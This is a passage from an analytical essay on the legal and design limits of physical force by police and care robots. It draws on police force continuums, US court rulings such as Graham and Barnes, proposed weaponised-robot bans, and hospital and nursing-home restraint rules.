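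Protective contact is the one kind of force for which letting a robot act on its own is fairly easy to defend, because a person falling downstairs cannot wait for an operator. The robot mainly has to predict motion, which machines do well, and does not have to guess whether anyone is hostile, though it may still mistake a deliberate movement for a fall. The defense holds only if the robot lets go once the person is steady and calls a human.

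### Refusing to build police robots

Williams and Haring (2023), in *No Justice, No Robots*, argue that roboticists should collaborate with police only if they have well-grounded trust in them, and must not if they have well-grounded distrust. They examine individual officers, police organisations and relations between people, using evidence about how police use robots and about policing in general.

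Refusing to build the robot can raise its cost and delay it, even if, as is often true, a less scrupulous engineer will build it anyway. That excuse would also cover almost any harmful work. A more serious objection to the argument for refusing is that, taken strictly, it would also stop roboticists from building a bomb-disposal robot for a distrusted police department, although that robot mostly saves lives.

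Distrust of the police also may not have to extend to every department. Chula Vista's police held town halls and asked for public comment on their drone policy before launching the drones, and they publish flight data. Isaacs and colleagues call such openness exceedingly rare. Someone who accepts Williams and Haring's principle could therefore work with a few departments and refuse the rest, unless the case against policing as a whole is strong enough to outweigh a good local record. The same test could apply outside policing, for instance to a care home with a history of tying residents to chairs.

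In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and several other robot makers made a narrower refusal, pledging not to weaponise their products. Such promises are up to each company. EFF reports that Adam Bry, who runs the drone maker Skydio, said it was "ultimately misguided" for a company to ban customers from certain uses. Bry was answering a question about the military, but Skydio is also a major supplier of police drones.

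### Rules proposed and in force

US federal law forbids people to fly drones carrying dangerous weapons without permission from the aviation regulator, and Isaacs and colleagues counted seven states that had addressed armed drones by 2023. The federal rule does not cover robots on the ground, and states have mostly not addressed them. Writing for EFF in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, Guariglia (2026) slightly overstated the gap by claiming that Americans have no laws protecting them from armed police drones and robots.

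#### San Francisco

California requires police to get local approval for military-style equipment, so in 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors had to decide whether a police robot may use force. The board first agreed that police could kill with a robot when the risk to life was imminent and "outweighs any other force option available", according to Marketplace's *Real-world RoboCop* (2022). The wording was poor because it weighs a risk against an option, whereas proportionality compares two harms.

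The board dropped the plan in December 2022 after a public backlash. In a 2026 account, EFF calls San Francisco the first city to ban police from using deadly force through robots, but criticises the policy for covering only deadly force, which means it would not apply to a robot with pepper spray.

#### California

In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature unanimously passed AB 2681, which would have made it an offence to make, sell or operate a robot equipped with a weapon. Police Magazine's *California Governor Vetoes Bill That Would Prohibit Police Use of Weaponized Drones* (2024) reported that the bill had no exception for the police. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that police must "sometimes use remotely operated robots to deploy less-lethal force" (quoted in Governing).

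Newsom's reason supports an exception for human operators using less-lethal weapons, but not for autonomous force or privately owned armed robots. A bill with a narrow police exception might have met his objection.

#### Massachusetts

The most advanced proposal is the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), also known as the Responsible Robotics Act. It would ban anyone from making, selling, possessing or operating a robot or drone equipped with a weapon, including chemical irritants, and violators would face at least 18 months in custody. It would also ban anyone, police included, from knowingly using a robot to threaten a crime, criminally harass someone or "physically restrain" them. The bill would allow victims to sue.

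The police exception is narrower than press accounts suggest. The Daily Hampshire Gazette wrote that police could still use armed robots for bomb disposal "or imminent threats". Under the bill's text, police could use them to dispose of explosives, to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and for related training. That would allow blowing open a door to reach a hostage, but not killing a gunman, as in Dallas, or gassing or pinning a man, as in Lubbock. The training clause seems to contain a drafting mistake, because it refers to itself and omits bomb disposal.

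The bill's ban on restraint has no exception for health care. Its definition of a robot covers many mobile care robots, and the attorney general could grant waivers only for certain defence work, for technology that counters weaponised robots, and for education or entertainment. Someone who knowingly used a robot to hold a confused resident back from a stairwell might therefore commit a crime punishable by up to two and a half years in custody, which the drafters may not have intended. Because the bill does not define "restrain", a court might read it more leniently, but a care home would be unwise to count on that. A one-line exception for brief protective contact would solve the problem.

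The weapons ban may also have a gap in the other direction, because it applies to a robot "equipped or mounted with a weapon". A school drone carrying pepper spray clearly fits that wording, but a prosecutor would have more trouble applying it to a drone with no weapon attached that a pilot flies into someone at 60 mph.

The House passed the bill by 155 votes to 1 on 20 May 2026, and it went to the Senate Committee on Ways and Means the next day. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) showed no further action by 2 September, a month after the formal session ended. Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (2026), a law firm's analysis, had suggested that legislators might fold the bill into a larger economic bill. The Senate tried that in 2024 with an earlier version, which did not become law.

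#### New York

New York legislators have proposed several measures. One is aimed at private owners, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. Another, quoted in Governing, would ban armed police robots and unarmed ones that "may potentially cause injury". Read literally, that covers nearly all patrol robots, because they are heavy enough to knock over a child. In July 2026 Mintz still described New York as having begun to propose such laws, behind Massachusetts.

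#### What campaigners and scholars want

EFF wants a law that forbids both drones and ground robots from causing any bodily harm, whether by bullets, Tasers, pepper spray or ramming. It also wants cities and states to stop buying armed machines. Including ramming would close the possible gap in the Massachusetts bill. But the ban would also forbid a drone from knocking down a gunman in a classroom. EFF mainly replies that nobody has shown the drones would work on a real attacker.

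The Policing Project, a research centre at New York University's law school to which Isaacs and Friedman belong, takes a position between a ban and permission. Isaacs told Governing that his team supports a moratorium. He said armed robots might sometimes be appropriate, but the evidence "isn't there" yet. The project's framework, *Police Robots*, covers drones and ground robots, and appears to oppose both lethal and non-lethal force, according to a summary by NCJA, an American criminal justice association.

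A moratorium fits the evidence better than a permanent ban, since nobody knows whether distance makes operators calmer or more careless. But it should name the findings that would end it, or it will last until a shocking crime makes it unpopular. Simulations could test whether trained operators wait longer before using force than officers on the scene, and whether they can tell a surrendering person from a resisting one on a screen. Neither test requires arming a robot that meets the public. In the meantime, the framework's section on accountability recommends that regulation specify a robot's permitted uses in detail, so that individual officers do not decide them case by case.

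### When a person may use force against a robot

The law of self-defence assumes a human attacker. If an operator uses a robot to attack someone, the operator is the attacker and the robot is his weapon. The victim may use reasonable force, and breaking the robot is much like knocking a club out of the operator's hand.

If the robot acts by itself because of a fault or bad design, the person faces a dangerous object that belongs to someone else. Section 228 of the German Civil Code fits this case well. It lets a person damage or destroy another's property to avert a danger that the property itself poses, if this is necessary and the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. The person owes compensation only if they were to blame for the danger. Common-law countries reach broadly similar results through the defence of necessity, though less neatly.

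Suppose a robot's gripper is closing on a visitor's wrist. If a working stop button is within reach, the visitor doesn't need to smash the robot's arm. Otherwise the visitor may smash it, however expensive it is, because preventing a broken wrist matters more than preserving the machine. Someone who merely dislikes being filmed has a much weaker case for destroying the camera. In the United States, destroying a camera on a drone may also be a federal crime, because federal law treats drones as aircraft.

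People will often be mistaken about what a robot will do. It has no expression to read, and a parent who sees one rolling towards a toddler cannot know that it will swerve. English law accepts an honest belief in danger as a basis for self-defence, while most American states require the belief to be reasonable. Under either standard, a court should consider how the robot's behaviour appeared to the person in its path and give little weight to the robot's planned movements.

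Police robots are a harder case. People may not resist a lawful arrest, and many American states forbid them to resist even an unlawful one if they know that the person arresting them is an officer, although they may usually defend themselves against excessive force. Legislators wrote these rules for human officers, and it is unclear how they apply when a machine takes hold of someone. The person may not know whether the machine belongs to the police, a shop or a prankster. A police robot should therefore carry clear markings and announce who is operating it and for what purpose before it touches anyone.

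Whatever the law allows the person to do, a blow to the robot's casing should never raise the level of force it may use, because it may not use force to protect itself. In a care home, a blow should usually make the robot stop and let go safely. A resident with dementia who hits a gripper may not understand what is holding her, and she may have no other way to refuse. A home that wants her family to pay for the repair should first have to show that the robot let go when she pulled away.

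## What police force rules offer a robot's designer

American police departments have tried since the 1970s to write rules for how much force an officer may use against each level of resistance. Their usual tool, the force continuum, pairs each kind of behaviour with a permitted response, so it looks easy to copy into a robot. But many police lawyers consider it a mistake even for human officers, and American courts judge force by a different test.

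### How a force continuum works

Gregory Connor, a professor, drew up the first use-of-force continuum in the mid-1970s, according to *Should Your Agency Resurrect the Use-of-Force Continuum?*, a Police Magazine article by Eric Daigle, a lawyer and former officer. Defensive tactics classes taught officers how to use force, and police trainers wanted something that explained when to use it.

A continuum has two scales. One ranks what the person does, from obeying to trying to kill someone. The other ranks what the officer may do, from simply being present to firing a gun. Many policies then link the two, so that each level of resistance has a most severe permitted response. The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC, or MPD, links them in four rows, in a version that took effect in January 2022:

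| Level | What the person does | Most force allowed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive resister | Ignores lawful orders, perhaps arguing, but makes no physical effort | Control holds | Firm grip, leaning on the legs |
| Active resister | Braces, tenses, pushes or makes clear he won't be held, or acts as if he may be armed | Techniques that may hurt but should not generally injure | Pepper spray, wrist locks, takedowns, pinning with a shield |
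| Threatening assailant | Attacks someone or is about to, without an imminent threat of death or serious injury | Anything short of deadly force | Punches, baton strikes, stun devices |
| Active assailant | Puts an officer or another person in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Deadly force | Gunfire, a blow to the head with a hard object |

Suppose a man sits on a station platform after closing time and ignores an order to leave. An officer may take a firm grip on his arm. If he tenses the arm, the officer may use a wrist lock or pepper spray. If he swings a fist, the officer may use a baton or a stun device. If he lunges with a knife, the officer may shoot, but only if deadly force is immediately necessary and the other options have failed or would not reasonably work. Once he drops the knife and sits down again, the officer may use no more than a firm grip.

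The step from the first row to the second is the most troubling to automate. A robot would have to detect a tensed arm by comparing a force sensor's reading with a threshold, so a small error in the reading could lead it to use pepper spray instead of a firm grip. The third row also covers people who are attacking themselves, so it would group a distressed patient who is hitting his own head with a man who is hitting an officer.

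Washington's table sets ceilings, but some other departments describe a sequence. The Lower Merion Police Department in Pennsylvania calls its model a "logical progression" that begins with the officer's presence, although an officer may start at any stage if the person's behaviour demands it. Officers should raise the level of force only in response to "continued or increased resistance or threat". A robot that applied the word "continued" literally could use more and more force on a man who only stayed seated. Under Washington's table, he would stay in the first row however long he sat there.

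### How courts judge force

American courts judge police force by whether it was objectively reasonable, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Graham v. Connor* (1989), rather than by a ladder of force. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who felt an insulin reaction coming on, hurried into a shop for orange juice and left quickly when he saw the queue. An officer found this suspicious and stopped the car he was riding in. The police took him for a drunk, handcuffed him and broke a bone in his foot.

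The Court did not decide whether that force was excessive. It told the lower courts to ask what a reasonable officer on the scene would have done, given how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was actively resisting or fleeing. They also had to allow for split-second decisions and avoid judging with hindsight. A robot given only the table's four rows could easily repeat the officers' mistake, because the table doesn't distinguish a medical emergency from defiance.

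For years some courts applied the test only to the instant when the officer felt threatened. In 2016 Roberto Felix, an officer near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill, shouted twice at him not to move, and shot him dead. He fired the first shot two seconds after jumping. The lower courts considered just those two seconds, when Felix was clinging to a moving car, and ruled in his favour.

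In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule. A court must also consider what led up to the shooting, including the reason for the stop and any warnings, although the final moment will often matter most. Earlier events can help either side, because they can make an ambiguous movement look more or less threatening. How far back a court looks can also change the result. The appeal judge who wrote the ruling for Felix under the old rule added that he would have found the shooting unreasonable on the full facts.

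The justices did not decide whether an officer who creates the danger, as Felix arguably did by jumping onto the car, has a weaker case for using force.

The United Nations' Basic Principles are stricter than *Graham*, which lets an officer choose any reasonable response to the man on the platform. Under the principles' necessity test, the officer may grip his arm only if talking or waiting would not work. The principles are stricter still about firearms, which officers may use only against grave threats to life and only when less extreme means are insufficient. Officers may kill intentionally only when strictly unavoidable to protect life. The principles are not a treaty, however, and American courts do not enforce them.

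American departments may still set a higher standard than *Graham*. The Stanford Center for Racial Justice points out that the Court set a minimum threshold for liability and did not specify when officers may use force. In *Police Use of Force Policies Across America*, Sutton and Dahir (2025) compared the rules of the 100 largest US cities, collected up to 2023. Of these cities, 48 required force to be necessary in some sense, not merely reasonable. Oakland, for example, requires force to be reasonable, necessary and proportional.

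### The dispute over the ladder

Daigle argues that a force continuum misstates the law, because the *Graham* test depends on all the circumstances, while a continuum depends mostly on resistance. He also thinks a continuum teaches officers to move up one level at a time instead of making a decision, and that this may lead them to use more force. He gives no figures for that effect, but the worry is plausible. An officer who has just seen one level of force fail may go to the next when he could have stepped back.

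Several agencies agreed with the critics. San Jose's police began to move away from the continuum in 2000, the FBI in 2002 and the Los Angeles police in 2009. Starting in 2012, the US Department of Justice no longer required a continuum in its court-supervised agreements with police departments.

Some departments kept the continuum but tried to stop officers from reading it as a sequence of steps. Terrill, Paoline and Ingram (2011) describe two of them in *Assessing Police Use of Force Policy and Outcomes*. Charlotte-Mecklenburg stated in its policy that its scale was not a step-by-step progression. Colorado Springs drew a wheel with deadly force between chemical spray and gentle holds, so that nobody would read it as a sequence, but its written text still set out resistance as a progression and matched force to it.

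A different criticism is that force continuums rank types of force in the wrong order. Mourtgos, Adams and Baty, in *Police use-of-force policies should be replaced*, examined more than 700 incidents from 2018 in which officers of one large city department used non-lethal force. They scored each type of force by the resistance officers were facing when they used it. Pepper spray scored below physical force (pushing, punching and kicking), although the department's continuum ranked it higher. Physical force, batons and Tasers scored nearly the same.

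This is good evidence that officers did not treat the levels of the continuum as distinct, but weaker evidence about harm, because the scores reflect when officers used a tactic and not how badly it hurt people. Mourtgos and colleagues would replace the continuum with the legal test itself. The National Consensus Policy, which the International Association of Chiefs of Police has adopted, would do the same and strongly discourages continua.

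Defenders of continuums argue that officers need more specific rules than the legal test provides. Sutton and Dahir quote the scholar Michael Smith, who found the Supreme Court's rules "too vague to provide meaningful guidance to the police". An officer who knows only that he must be reasonable does not know whether he may spray a man who stiffens his arm. A continuum sets that rule in advance, so the public can read it and object to it. Campaign Zero, a police reform group, includes a continuum among the eight policies it promotes as "8 Can't Wait".

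One critic, whom Terrill and colleagues quote, objected that a force continuum "purports to provide a mechanical application" when officers should be assessing the threat. This is hardly an objection for a robot, because its software will apply some rule mechanically whatever its designer does. The designer can only choose whether outsiders can inspect that rule or whether it is hidden in a trained model. But the critics' other point, that resistance alone is a poor guide to how much force a situation needs, still holds for robots.

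### What comparisons of departments have found

Terrill and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. In 2006 and 2007 they surveyed 1,083 American police and sheriffs' departments by post and received 662 replies. More than 90% of the largest departments replied but fewer than 40% of the smallest, so the results mostly describe medium and large departments. Of the 641 that said whether they used a continuum, 518 (81%) did, and nearly three-quarters of those used a straight ladder.

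The departments agreed on little else. The 476 that described their ladders in enough detail ranked force in 123 different ways, an average of fewer than four departments per ranking, so a robot's designer has no standard police ladder to copy. For example, nearly 60% placed stun devices at the same level as batons, a quarter with punches and kicks, 13% with painful holds and 2% with guns.

The researchers then studied two years of records from eight cities and surveyed their patrol officers. No policy was best on every outcome:

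- In Columbus, Ohio, officers used the least force relative to the resistance they met and had the fewest injuries, but the city had the second-highest rate of complaints.
- St. Petersburg, Florida, had the fewest injuries to citizens and the fewest complaints, but its officers thought the least of their policy's usefulness.
- Officers in Knoxville, Tennessee, liked their policy best and were injured most.

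Columbus's policy ranked types of force but did not link them to resistance, so its officers' relative restraint is hard to explain if such a link is what restrains officers. Fort Wayne, Indiana, also had no explicit link, but its officers used the second-most force relative to resistance. Training, supervision or local habits may explain more of the difference than the written policy does. All eight cities had some kind of force continuum, so the study cannot show how a department without one would have done.

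Two later studies looked for an effect of the policies in Campaign Zero's list. McCreary, Craig and colleagues, in *Can 8 Wait?*, a Florida State University report, read the policies of 65 Florida agencies in 2021. Of these, 53 still had a continuum or something similar, though Daigle calls the continuum obsolete. Three policies were associated with significantly fewer force reports: having a continuum, requiring de-escalation, and requiring officers to exhaust alternatives before using deadly force.

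McCreary and colleagues describe these as effects, but the data show only a correlation. They also warn that they had few observations. For the continuum, they compared 53 agencies that had one with 12 that did not. The state's records cover only deaths, serious injuries and gunshots, so they contain almost nothing about grips, holds and shoves, the kinds of force a robot is most likely to use.

*Examining the Impact of Police Use of Force Policy Characteristics* (Shelfer, 2024) compared rates of force per 1,000 arrests in 114 large city police departments. Departments with more restrictive policies did not use less force. They also did not have fewer injuries or deaths, although only 42 departments had data good enough for that comparison. Shelfer concluded that changing the policy alone is unlikely to reduce force by much, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

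I would trust the national result over the Florida one, because its sample was larger and its measure of force broader. But neither helps a robot's designer much in judging whether a limit would work in software. The police studies mostly measure how well written policies change what officers do, which depends on officers remembering a policy, agreeing with it or fearing the consequences of breaking it. A limit in a robot's controller, by contrast, applies every time the robot correctly detects the conditions for it.

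Studies also disagree about whether using force early prevents a longer struggle, so they don't justify letting a robot grab someone pre-emptively. Terrill and colleagues describe research in Miami-Dade, Florida, in which pre-emptive force seemed to reduce the number of forceful incidents. Terrill's earlier work in Indianapolis and St. Petersburg found that it led to more force later.

### "Response to resistance"

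In *Tenn. Police Department Changes How Officers Describe Use of Force*, Vince (September 2026) reported that Nashville's police had begun to say "response to resistance" instead of "use of force". The department said a growing number of agencies were adopting the phrase because it describes lawful force more accurately.

Columbus and St. Petersburg already had versions of the phrase in the policies that Terrill's team studied, and the Saint Paul Police Department's *Response to Resistance or Aggression* (2021) has it in the title. A new name does not necessarily mean a looser rule. According to Sutton and Dahir, Nashville had earlier tightened its standard from "reasonably necessary" to "necessary" force and added a proportionality principle.

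The phrase "response to resistance" assumes that the person resisted first, which is not always true. In Terrill's earlier research, officers were often patient with people who resisted, but were more likely to use more force than the behaviour called for when people did not resist. A report form with that heading has no obvious place to record force used on someone who did not resist.

A robot's log should therefore record the robot's action and the person's resistance as separate events, each with its own time. In the cardigan case, the log would show that the robot was already pulling the sleeve when the resident drew back her arm. If the designer had named the whole event "response to resistance", a reader would probably think she had resisted first.

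### What a machine can use

Police limits on how much force is allowed at each level of resistance work well for robots, provided that the designer treats them as maximums. Some police rules also order the officer to act. Under the Wisconsin Dells Police Department's *Use of Force* (2025), an officer who meets passive resistance to arrest "shall bodily remove" the person, with regard for their safety. A robot with that rule would start lifting a limp protester before anyone had considered whether the robot could wait.

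A robot's designer can adopt the ceilings on force from police rules, but not the ranking of tactics. A firm grip is near the bottom of Washington's table because an officer's hand seldom breaks a bone, but a steel gripper might. Leaning on someone's legs is fairly mild when an officer does it, but a 400-pound patrol robot could cause serious injury that way. Each machine needs its own ranking, based on measurements of how badly each action can hurt someone.

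Many robots lack the milder kinds of force that police can use. An officer facing an active resister can choose a wrist lock, while a drone with a loudspeaker and pepper spray can only talk or spray. The maximum force allowed against active resistance should be lower for the drone than for an officer, because otherwise it will use spray on people an officer would have restrained by hand.

A second ceiling on force could depend on how much danger the person poses to anyone, including themselves, and the robot would have to obey whichever ceiling was lower. A man who twists free and walks off down an empty street is an active resister but endangers nobody, so the robot would have to let him go. A police department that wanted robots to help with arrests would need to raise the second ceiling and defend that choice in public.

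Police rules on warnings can also apply to robots, which may be better at giving warnings than officers are. Lower Merion's officers must give people time to obey when feasible, unless the delay would endanger someone or let the person escape. Felix warned Barnes, but Barnes had at most two seconds to hear him, understand and brake. A designer can set a minimum time between a robot's order and any contact, perhaps ten seconds, and require any human who shortens it to record the reason.

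Police rules increasingly include a duty to step down, or reduce force as resistance falls. Sutton and Dahir found it in 56 of the 100 cities. The Wisconsin Dells Police Department forbids officers to continue using force on someone who has ceased to resist, "except mere physical restraint". That exception makes sense for an officer handcuffing a suspect, but in a robot's rules it would cancel most of the duty, because holding someone is the main force many robots can use. A robot should also have to loosen its hold as resistance falls, unless a named human decides that the hold must continue and gives a reason.

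Some of the narrower police limits could be programmed into a robot almost as written. In 47 of the 100 cities, officers may not use a Taser on someone for more than three cycles of five seconds. In 11, they must justify every baton strike separately. In 26, they may not put their weight on a person's neck, chest or spine. An officer in a fight can lose count or fail to notice where his knee is. A robot can count reliably, but it would need good sensing to know which part of the body it was pressing on.

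### What does not carry over

*Graham*'s test cannot serve as a robot's rule. In *Barnes*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that excessive-force cases have no "easy-to-apply legal test" and no "on/off switch", but a robot's controller must eventually either close the gripper or leave it open. A designer could train a model on past cases to predict what judges would find reasonable, but would have little basis for applying its predictions to a machine, because the judges were ruling on frightened humans.

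If an operator orders the force, a court can still ask whether a reasonable officer would have done the same, though it would have to decide whether someone watching a screen counts as "on the scene". When the robot acts alone, the court has no officer's perception to assess. The robot's rules should therefore refer to things it can detect, such as a raised weapon or a person within reach, and not to what anyone might reasonably believe.

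*Barnes* is useful to designers because it shows which records a court will want. A robot's log should begin when the robot first approaches the person, and include what the robot said and how long it waited. A log that began at first contact would have the same fault as the moment-of-threat rule, which ignored earlier events.

Designers can also settle the question the justices left open. If a robot blocks a doorway and someone pushes past, the robot has provoked the resistance. Under the rule, resistance to the robot's own obstruction should not raise the ceiling on force.

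A robot's rules must not justify force by danger to the officer, since a robot has no life to protect. In Washington's table, this means deleting that danger from both assailant rows. The second row also needs to change. It treats someone who may be armed as an active resister, partly because a hidden gun threatens the officer who reaches for him. A robot can back away, so the suspicion that he is armed should count only if other people are close enough for him to hurt.

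Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned in a separate opinion in *Barnes*, which three other justices joined, that if police regularly let fleeing drivers go, more drivers would flee. This is also a serious argument against designing a robot that never holds anyone, because people would quickly learn that they could leave. A shop can accept losing some goods to avoid injuring customers. But if a police robot let a violent suspect leave, the harm could be much greater, so the department should keep an officer close enough to make the arrest.

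## What healthcare restraint rules offer a robot's designer

Hospitals and care homes have no common counterpart to the police force continuum, and American regulators once turned down a proposal for one. A commenter on a hospital restraint rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the two largest public health insurance programmes, suggested three classes, from least to most restrictive: holding a patient by hand, locking the patient in a room, and using belts or cuffs. CMS called this ranking "somewhat arbitrary" in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2006), because several patients had died while staff were holding them. It also declined to list steps for staff to work through, since the mildest option for one patient may be wrong for another.

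Healthcare rules mostly limit the reasons staff may restrain someone, how long the restraint may last and who must supervise it. A robot can track how long a restraint lasts better than a nurse can. But a human has to specify the purpose, because a grip that protects a patient and a grip that only saves staff time may produce the same sensor readings.

### The American hospital rule

CMS's rule, 42 CFR 482.13(e), applies to every hospital that takes part in Medicare or Medicaid, which is nearly all of them. The current text, *Condition of participation* in the government's online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), defines restraint as any manual method, device, material or equipment that prevents or limits free movement of a patient's arms, legs, body or head. A drug also counts if staff use it to control behaviour and it is not a standard treatment for the patient's condition.

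The definition leaves out holding a patient for a routine examination, to keep them from falling out of bed, or to let them take part safely in an activity. A robot may therefore hold a patient's arm still for a blood test, but only while the patient agrees. CMS explained that patients can refuse examinations, and that holding someone still against their will is restraint.

Staff may restrain a patient only to protect the immediate physical safety of the patient, a staff member or someone else, and never for coercion, discipline, convenience or retaliation. They therefore may not restrain a patient for smashing a robot in an empty room. Staff must also have determined that milder measures would not work, but they don't have to try those measures first if, for example, one patient is already attacking another.

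Suppose a patient is punching a nurse and staff hold him down. The rule then sets several limits:

- A doctor or other authorised practitioner must order the restraint. In an emergency, staff may start first, but must get the order during the restraint or immediately afterwards.
- A practitioner or specially trained nurse must see the patient face to face within an hour.
- Each order lasts at most four hours for an adult, two hours for a patient aged 9 to 17 and one hour for a younger child. The practitioner can renew it for up to 24 hours in total, and must then examine the patient before writing a new one.
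- Staff must end the restraint at the earliest possible time, however long the order has left to run.

The four-hour limit applies to the order and does not entitle anyone to hold the patient that long, so a designer should not use it as the robot's timer. The robot should instead follow the last requirement and let go when the danger ends, with a timer only as a backup, probably set in seconds. For patients who are not violent or self-destructive, each hospital sets its own renewal limits, so the federal rule sets no time limit that a designer could use for a robot that steadies a confused patient.

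Trained staff must also monitor the patient at intervals the hospital chooses. The medical record must describe the patient's behaviour, the restraint, any milder measures staff tried, how the patient responded and why the restraint continued. A robot could log the times and forces itself, but a human would have to write most of the reasons.

### England's Act and its test for negligible force

In 2010 Olaseni Lewis, a 23-year-old Black man, died after police officers restrained him in a London mental health hospital. His parents campaigned for what became the *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018*. The Act covers hospital units in England that treat inpatients for mental disorder, whether or not the patients are there voluntarily. It does not cover care homes.

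Since 31 March 2022, according to the Act's commencement notes, each organisation has had to appoint a senior "responsible person" for all its units. This person publishes a policy on reducing force, arranges training and keeps records. *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018: statutory guidance* (2021), issued by the health secretary, adds that the responsible person must sit on the organisation's board. They may delegate tasks but remain accountable for them. A hospital that bought a robot would therefore already have someone accountable for its policy on force.

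Each incident record must include the reason, place, date and duration, the type of force, any serious injury, any efforts to avoid force, and the name and job title of each staff member who used force. The organisation keeps each record for three years, and the government publishes yearly statistics based on such records.

Staff don't have to make this record if the force was "negligible", and the test for negligible force is close to a rule a robot could apply. The pressure must be light or gentle, proportionate, and the minimum necessary for care or therapy. It must also be part of the patient's care plan, and the patient must have given valid consent. If the patient cannot decide, staff must follow the law on acting in the patient's best interests.

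Even force that meets all these conditions stops being negligible if the patient resists, in words or physically. "Get off me" is enough, and so is struggling to regain control of her body. Distress is also enough by itself, even if it appears only afterwards. Several other events have the same effect, and a robot could learn of them at different times:

| What rules out "negligible" | When a robot could know |
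|---|---|
| Using force to take off clothing or remove a possession; any mechanical restraint | Before it starts |
| The patient struggles, tells it to stop or says it hurts | During contact |
| Someone else objects, including another patient | During contact or later |
| The patient is upset or distressed | During contact or after the robot has left |
| A scratch, mark or bruise on the patient or a staff member | Sometimes only the next day |

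A contact also cannot be classed as negligible if it involves rapid tranquillisation, more staff than the care plan specifies, or disproportionate force against a wall or floor. Some of this information arrives late, so a robot could mark a contact as negligible only provisionally, and staff would need a way to change the entry.

In the guidance's one example of negligible force, a staff member guides a patient away from harm with a flat hand, without gripping. The touch is so light that the patient can override it at any time. A robot could do this with a soft, flat pad that gives way when pushed, but not with a gripper around the wrist, however gently it closed.

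In law, this test decides only what staff must record, not whether the force was lawful. But a designer could use it more strictly, as the limit of what a robot may do without a human. The robot could guide or dress someone as long as she consented and neither resisted nor showed distress. At the first sign of resistance or distress, it would stop, let go safely and call a carer.

This rule would sometimes leave people without help. If a woman with dementia was already crying for an unrelated reason when the robot arrived, the robot would never start. A carer might sit with her for a while and find that a wash comforts her. The rule is still a sound default for a machine, because stopping usually only delays help until a person comes, provided the home has enough staff to send one.

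Staff who regularly use the same negligible force on a patient must also write a plan to reduce it. The plan covers why the force is necessary, what else they have tried, how much discomfort it causes and what would happen without it. A robot that steers the same man to dinner every evening would need such a plan, even if he never objected.

A designer has little reason to copy the exemption from recording. The government wanted to keep paperwork proportionate, but a robot can log every contact with almost no extra work. *Mental Health Units (Use of Force) Act 2018 statutory guidance consultation response* also reports that most individual respondents opposed the exemption. Logging every contact would create a privacy problem, however, because the log would describe each time someone helped a patient wash.

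### When someone refuses washing, dressing or food

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 governs most care of adults who cannot make a decision for themselves, in hospitals, care homes and their own homes. It treats the use or threat of force to do something a person resists as restraint. Restricting her movement is also restraint, whether or not she resists. A carer who restrains someone has legal protection only under these conditions:

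- The carer has taken reasonable steps to find out whether the person can make this decision, and reasonably believes that she cannot.
- The carer reasonably believes that the act is in her best interests.
- The carer reasonably believes that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to her.
- The restraint is proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is.

Forcing a cardigan onto a resident who pulls her arm back would almost always fail these conditions, for the same reasons it fails the tests of necessity and proportionality. But if a resident has faeces on broken skin, infection is a real danger, and a carer who has tried waiting and a change of staff may be able to hold her hand away briefly while a colleague cleans the wound. That would not justify washing her hair as well. The conditions concern only harm to the resident herself, so a hold that protects a nurse needs another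 ground, such as defence of others.

These conditions are hard to apply to a robot because they depend on what the carer reasonably believes. A program that outputs "lacks capacity: 94%" has not formed a belief in the legal sense, or at least no court is known to have treated such an output as one. The belief would have to be held by the carer who started the robot, and it could be out of date a minute later, when the resident says clearly that she wants to be left alone. On a cautious reading, the carer must be present and renew the decision when the resident resists.

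American nursing home rules are stricter about refused care. CMS's *State Operations Manual*, in guidance to inspectors that took effect in April 2025, lists holding down a resident who is refusing care as a physical restraint. The guidance forbids restraint for staff convenience, and one of its examples is staff holding the arms and legs of a confused resident who becomes combative so that they can complete the care. The only exception to this example is a brief hold to give immediate medical care that a practitioner has ordered in an emergency. CMS's *Physical Restraints Critical Element Pathway* (2023), an inspectors' form, repeats both the example and the exception.

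The English guidance, by contrast, recognizes that staff may find it difficult to avoid force when a patient resists personal care, though it still requires the force to be lawful and proportionate. A manufacturer that sells to both countries would do best to follow the American rule and build a robot that never uses force to finish care a resident has refused. Few English residents would be worse off, since a carer could still step in for the rare wash that cannot wait.

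The American guidance also defines "convenience" broadly, to cover anything that changes a resident's behaviour so that she needs less effort or care and that is not in her best interest, whether or not staff intended that effect. Homes buy care robots largely to save staff effort, so an inspector may well ask whether a robot held a resident for her benefit or to save staff work. The family's permission would not help the home, because relatives may refuse a restraint but cannot demand one that no medical symptom requires.

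The same guidance complicates the case for letting a robot grab residents to prevent falls. CMS states that falls generally do not count as a medical symptom that warrants restraint, that there is no evidence restraints reduce falls, and that people who fall while restrained are often hurt worse. The evidence concerns devices such as belts, bed rails and alarms, not a momentary catch. Catching a resident who has already lost her balance probably isn't restraint, because it doesn't limit a movement she chose, but holding her back because she might fall probably is. Stopping a resident at the stairwell lies between these cases, and a home that relied on a robot to do it would have to explain why it had not fitted a gate.

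A feeding arm needs a simpler rule for when someone refuses food. It should never push a spoon past closed lips, because the person could choke. The English guidance mentions tube feeding for patients with eating disorders as another case where force may be hard to avoid, but that is work for a clinical team.

### How often staff use restraint, and how it kills

No single figure describes how often staff restrain people, because each count measures something different. American nursing homes report that they physically restrain well under 1% of long-stay residents daily, but that measure covers devices such as belts and chairs that prevent rising, and would miss a carer who held a resident's wrists every morning to wash her. Inspection citations count the faults inspectors find rather than how often staff hold someone. ReadyRule's *Federal Tag F604 Respect and Dignity*, a compliance website's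 summary of CMS records, counts 1,425 nursing homes cited under the restraint rule, or one in ten, and classes 6% of these as serious.

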